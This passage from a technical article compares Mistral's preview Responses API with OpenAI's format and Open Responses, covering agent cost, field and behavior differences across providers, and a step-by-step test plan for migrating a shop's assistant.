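Now suppose the shop wants to compare 500 product pages with the manufacturers' manuals and correct the errors. The agent has to find each manual, read it, run code to compare measurements, and propose changes for an employee to approve. This could take most of a day.

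The Agents SDK is the right choice among Mistral's interfaces, even though it is still in preview. Over many hours, a server may restart, a connection will drop, and the employee may be away while approvals are waiting. The developer could build recovery from these interruptions on the Responses API, but that would take more time than the product pages themselves. Since the job only proposes changes, a broken SDK update would delay the work but not harm customers.

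How the developer divides the job affects the cost more than the choice of interface does. At the growth rates used above, one agent making 500 requests in one session would send 63 million input tokens. Ten agents making 50 requests each would send about 7 million in total, because each has a much shorter history to repeat. With GLM 5.3 Flash and no caching, that lowers the input cost from $9.51 to $1.07. The SDK supports this through subagents, which work on separate tasks in parallel and report back to the main agent. Dividing the job works here because the page for a kettle doesn't depend on the page for a teapot. In a job where each step depends on the previous one, such as debugging a program, separate agents would lack information they need.

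Some long jobs don't need an agent because their steps are known in advance. For example, if the shop already has the manuals and wants the same three measurements from each, ordinary code can send one Chat Completions request per product. For processes with fixed steps, retries and branches, Mistral AI recommends another of its products, Workflows.

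## How far it matches OpenAI's Responses format

Many developers who try Mistral's Responses API will already have code written for OpenAI's. OpenAI introduced its version in March 2025 to combine two older interfaces. Chat Completions was simple but required developers to manage the conversation history and run tools themselves, while the Assistants API stored conversations and ran some tools on OpenAI's servers. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Assistants API on 26 August 2026, but it kept Chat Completions.

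OpenAI has added a lot to the format since then. Its documentation now has guides to a background mode for long jobs, a WebSocket mode that keeps one connection open, steering a model mid-turn, running several agents, and compaction, which shortens a long conversation. An exact copy of the API as it was in March 2025 would have none of these features. A provider that calls its API compatible with OpenAI's may therefore mean an older or smaller version than a developer expects.

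### Open Responses

In January 2026, OpenAI and several partners, including Hugging Face, OpenRouter and Vercel, published Open Responses, a version of the format that any provider can implement. It defines a model's output as a list of typed items, each with a status, and a stream as a series of named events. Providers can add their own item types if they prefix the names, as in `acme:search_result`, so that clients can recognize them. The specification doesn't require servers to store conversations, so Mistral's stateless design would be acceptable.

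The project also publishes automated tests for basic cases such as streaming and tool calls. A server that passes them can read and write the format. The tests don't cover every optional setting or show whether a model uses its tools well.

Developers can use Mistral's models through Open Responses without using Mistral's API. AI SDK, Vercel's programming library, can connect to any server that follows the specification. Its documentation gives an example with Ministral 3 14B, one of Mistral's downloadable models, and a server address on the developer's own computer. The server software determines the format in that setup, so the example doesn't show whether Mistral's hosted API follows the specification.

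### Shape, fields and behavior

"Compatible" can mean at least three things. Two APIs have the same request shape if both accept a basic request with the same structure and names. They support the same fields if both also accept the same optional settings. They have the same behavior if those settings have the same effects.

Suppose the shop's customer asks, "Is the teapot in the same parcel?", and the application sends this question with a `previous_response_id`, which identifies the stored response OpenAI's server should continue from. A server that supports the field loads the earlier conversation. Another server might read the request correctly but return an error because it stores nothing. A third might ignore the field and give the model only the question, so the model would lack the context to identify the teapot and might guess.

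A server that can read a request in OpenAI's Responses format may not support every field in it. Returning an error for an unsupported field is inconvenient, but the developer finds the problem on the first day of testing. Ignoring the field is worse, because the application receives a normal-looking answer. Mistral's practice of rejecting unsupported parameters therefore helps anyone moving code from OpenAI, if the Responses API follows it too.

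An application needs compatibility only for the parts of the format it uses. The shop's assistant needs messages, function calls and reasoning items, so missing support for background jobs wouldn't affect it. Langdock, which gives companies access to models from several providers, says in *OpenAI Responses API* that it implements OpenAI's request and response shape for the fields it lists. A developer can check that list against the application's code, so it is more useful than a general promise of compatibility.

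### Where other providers' versions differ

Stored conversations are the most common gap. *AI Endpoints*, from the French cloud company OVHcloud, describes statefulness and built-in tools as the advanced features of the Responses format, but OVHcloud's own service doesn't manage conversation state. OVHcloud tells developers to send `store: false` with every request. OpenRouter calls its stateless beta a drop-in replacement for OpenAI's API. That description is accurate only for programs that already send their full history instead of relying on `previous_response_id`.

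Eden AI forwards requests to many companies' models. It can continue a stored response only if the company behind the model natively supports the Responses API; otherwise, the client has to keep the history. An application could therefore lose the earlier conversation when the developer changes only the model's name. The simplest way to avoid this is to send the full history with every request, as Mistral's API requires anyway.

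Some providers label their versions as unfinished. FriendliAI's *Responses* covers streaming, structured outputs, reasoning controls, function calls and custom tool calls, in which a model can send a tool free text instead of JSON. Many providers offer less, but FriendliAI still calls the API a beta and warns of unexpected behavior.

Support can also vary within one company's service. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for hosted models, has two endpoints that accept Responses requests, but OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS models work with the Responses API on only one of them. The other accepts those models through Chat Completions. OVHcloud also warns that parameters and behavior may differ between models. These differences are a reason for caution about the report that Mistral's preview covers every hosted chat model. Large 4 and GLM 5.3 may both accept a basic request but allow different settings,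 as they already do for reasoning effort.

The request schema of mistral.rs, an independent server and not Mistral's API, includes `max_tool_calls`, which in OpenAI's API limits the number of calls to built-in tools. But according to mistral.rs' *Use the OpenAI Responses API*, any value for this field causes an error, so a request can match the schema and still be refused. mistral.rs also accepts settings that OpenAI's API doesn't have, such as `min_p` and `top_k`, which restrict the tokens a model can choose from. Code that relies on them may fail elsewhere.

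### The same setting with a different effect

The hardest differences to notice are in behavior, because the server returns no error. Temperature is a good example. It controls how much a model's choice of tokens varies. The server divides each possible token's score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. If there are only two candidates and their scores differ by 2, the less likely token has this probability at temperature *T*:

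1 / (1 + e^(2/*T*))

This is 12% at a temperature of 1 and 27% at a temperature of 2.

OpenAI's format allows temperatures up to 2. xAI, which makes the Grok models, accepts the same range but never samples above 1, according to xAI's *Inference API*. A developer who asks for 2 gets the 12% chance rather than the 27% chance. The response repeats the requested value, so a program that checks the returned settings would still find 2. xAI documents the limit clearly, but a developer who assumes the field works as it does at OpenAI has no reason to look it up.

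Mistral itself changed the effect of a given temperature in November 2024, when it began multiplying the temperature for three of its models by 0.43. A developer who kept sending a temperature of 1 then got an effective temperature of 0.43, which lowers the less likely token's chance in the example above from 12% to just under 1%. Mistral made the change to unify its models' behavior, which is reasonable because the same temperature can produce very different text from different models. For the same reason, copying a temperature setting from OpenAI's API to Mistral's is unlikely to reproduce the old results, even if both servers apply the number exactly.

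Differences in how servers handle instructions could do the shop more damage. Aleph Alpha offers software that sits between an application and a stateless server and adds stored conversations. It carries the developer's instructions forward, so the application needs to send them only once. In OpenAI's API, a request that continues from a stored response doesn't inherit the earlier `instructions` field. If the developer moved the shop's assistant from Aleph Alpha's software to OpenAI's API without changing the code, the model would get the instructions only with the first request. Later requests would still succeed, but the model would no longer have any rule the instructions contained, such as offering an exchange before a refund.

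A developer who moved the same code to Mistral's stateless API would also have to start sending the instructions with every request.

### What Mistral has published about compatibility

The line about the Responses API in Mistral's documentation index mentions neither OpenAI nor Open Responses. Mistral is more explicit about Chat Completions, where, according to its migration guide, developers can keep OpenAI's Python library if they change the base URL (the server's address) and the model name. The guide covers only Chat Completions, and the version with this advice is older than the Responses preview.

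If Mistral has taken the same approach with the new API and uses OpenAI's usual path, `/v1/responses`, the following code should work:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI(
    api_key=MISTRAL_API_KEY,
    base_url="https://api.mistral.ai/v1")

response = client.responses.create(
    model="mistral-large-4",
    input="What does a kettle do?")

print(response.model_dump_json(indent=2))
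```

Other organizations support OpenAI's library in this way. The sample code in *Create a response*, from the University of California, San Diego's Triton AI service, uses the library with the university's own server address. Triton AI still advises developers to test each model before putting it into production.

The code above prints the whole response because OpenAI's library doesn't strictly check what a server returns, so a request can appear to succeed when the format is wrong. If Mistral labeled its messages `message.output`, as it does in its Conversations API, the library's `output_text` shortcut would return an empty string and report no error.

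Mistral seems to be adapting its software to OpenAI's conventions. On 2 November, according to Releasebot, it updated mistral-common, a library that prepares input for its models, to convert OpenAI's "developer" role to "system". Both roles mark instructions from the application rather than from its user, and OpenAI uses "developer" for its newer models. The update suggests that people are sending OpenAI-style requests to Mistral's models and that Mistral wants them to work. But it was a quick fix to the library, which people also use to run Mistral's models on their own servers, so it doesn't establish that the hosted Responses API accepts the role.

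The table compares the main parts of OpenAI's format with what Mistral has published.

| Part of OpenAI's format | What Mistral has published | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Text, image and file inputs | Supported | Field names and accepted file types |
| "Developer" messages | Conversion in mistral-common only | Whether the hosted API accepts them |
| Streaming | Supported | Event names and how a stream ends |
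| Function calls | Supported | Whether `strict`, `tool_choice` and `parallel_tool_calls` work |
| Custom tools | Not mentioned | Whether the API rejects them |
| Built-in tools, such as web search | Not listed | Whether Mistral plans to add them |
| `store` and `previous_response_id` | The API is stateless | Whether `store: false` causes an error |
| `effort`, inside a `reasoning` object | Accepted levels for each model | Where the setting goes |
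| A schema for the answer, in `text.format` | Structured outputs, in general terms | The field name, and which models support it |
| Background mode | Not mentioned | Whether the API rejects it |

The `store` row could affect developers who have turned off OpenAI's default storage, because their programs already send `store: false`. The setting is redundant on a stateless API like Mistral's. But if Mistral's format doesn't include the field, its strict checking could reject every request that contains it.

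Structured outputs also need testing. Mistral AI mentions them in its overview of the two interfaces without specifying which one supports them. The overview seems to imply that both do, but the index entry for the Responses API doesn't mention them. In OpenAI's Chat Completions the schema goes in `response_format`, and in Responses it goes in `text.format`, so a developer who moves the setting over without renaming it may get an error.

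Mistral's basic request probably has the same shape as OpenAI's, given this evidence and how closely Mistral followed OpenAI with Chat Completions. Mistral almost certainly supports fewer fields, since so many of OpenAI's are built around stored conversations and built-in tools. Behavior depends on the model, so Large 4 would not respond like GPT-6.2 even if the formats were identical.

### Whether a shared format is worth having

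A shared format means developers have less code to rewrite, but the saving is fairly small for a single application. In the shop's assistant, only the code that builds requests, reads items and saves them depends on the format, and an experienced developer could probably rewrite it in a few days.

A shared format saves much more work for people who make tools for many models. Without one, the maker of a coding agent has to write and maintain a separate connection for every provider. Mistral benefits too, because its Vibe Code command-line tool can use any model behind an OpenAI-compatible API. Langdock offers its Responses API partly so that its customers can use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If Mistral's format is close enough to OpenAI's, some existing tools could work with Large 4 before anyone writes special support for it.

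A shared format also makes it easier to change suppliers. Large 4 is available through OpenRouter as well as from Mistral, and OpenRouter has a stateless API in the Responses format. If Mistral's servers were down, the shop could in principle send its saved history to OpenRouter and continue with the same model. OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies' servers, so this would help only if it had a host for Large 4 other than Mistral. There may not be many, because companies need a separate license from Mistral to sell access to the model. The developer would also have to check that OpenRouter accepts Mistral's reasoning items, particularly if they turn out to be encrypted.

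One objection is that OpenAI has too much influence over the format. It can change its server and its coding agent, Codex, together, while other providers have to catch up after their customers' requests have failed. For example, recent versions of Codex began to send a new kind of input item, and the service run by T-Systems, an IT company owned by Deutsche Telekom, rejected any request that contained one. T-Systems added support for the item on 14 November 2026, though it still describes its support for the Responses API as "very limited".

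Open Responses is the usual answer to this objection, since it gives providers a published specification to follow and a way to add their own features. It helps with the parts everyone has agreed on. But OpenAI helped write it, and a customer whose copy of Codex has stopped working won't be satisfied just because the server follows the specification. In practice, providers will have to support whatever the popular tools send. Chat Completions spread the same way, without a neutral specification, and developers still found it very useful.

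Features specific to one provider can also get lost when a gateway translates requests. Bifrost, one such gateway, removes cache instructions from messages it sends to Mistral. It also filters out parameters it treats as specific to OpenAI, including `prompt_cache_key`, which Mistral recommends for its own prompt caching. Without that key, the developer could pay more for the same answers and might notice only from the invoice.

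Mistral has features that OpenAI's format has no field for. Since March 2026, for example, developers have been able to apply Mistral's safety checks to a Chat Completions request by including a `guardrails` setting. Mistral could add the same field to its Responses API, just as mistral.rs has added sampling settings to its own. A shared format can therefore be a minimum, with extra features on top. This works well technically, but an application that uses the extra features becomes harder to move to another supplier. Developers should still use the features they need and keep a note of them in case they change suppliers, because the safety checks are useful now and the move may never happen.

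The objection about hidden differences in behavior is the most serious. If two APIs look the same, a developer can change one address, see a sensible answer and assume the job is done without reading the documentation, which they would need just to get a different-looking API working. Such a quick check would miss both xAI's temperature limit and Aleph Alpha's inherited instructions.

Models from different providers would seemingly behave differently even if each provider had its own format. A shared format saves developers time that they can spend on testing, and it makes testing easier because they can send identical requests to two providers and compare the results. On balance, the shared format seems worth having, but its value depends on developers continuing to test after their first request succeeds.

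### Tests before switching an application

A shop that wants to move its assistant from OpenAI's API to Mistral's could run these tests in order, using a copy of its database so that no test can cancel a real order:

1. Send one short question through OpenAI's library and print the whole response. Compare the item types, the status and the usage data with what the application's code expects.
2. Add a field that can't exist, such as `"banana": 1`. If the server returns an error, it checks field names, and the next test will be informative. If it accepts the banana, then its acceptance of any other field proves nothing.
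3. Add the optional fields the application uses, one at a time, and look for their effects as well as for errors. With `tool_choice` set to "none", for example, a request to look up order 1042 shouldn't produce a function call. Include `store: false`, and repeat the test for every model the shop plans to use.
4. Run the whole exchange about order 1042, with a lookup, a cancellation and a refusal by the customer. Return all reasoning items unchanged, and include a case in which the model makes two calls at once.
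5. Stream the same exchange and check that the assembled items have the right structure. Then set a very low token limit, and confirm that the application recognizes the incomplete output and doesn't run an unfinished call.
6. Replay old customer requests through both APIs and compare the resulting changes to the database instead of the wording of the replies. If 300 varied requests produce no wrong cancellation, the true error rate is probably below 1%, by the statistical rule that the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. That could still mean as many as 100 wrong cancellations in 10,000 conversations, so the customer's approval button should stay.
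7. Move a small share of real conversations first, and keep the old connection ready. Finish each conversation with the provider that started it, so that neither has to accept the other's reasoning items.
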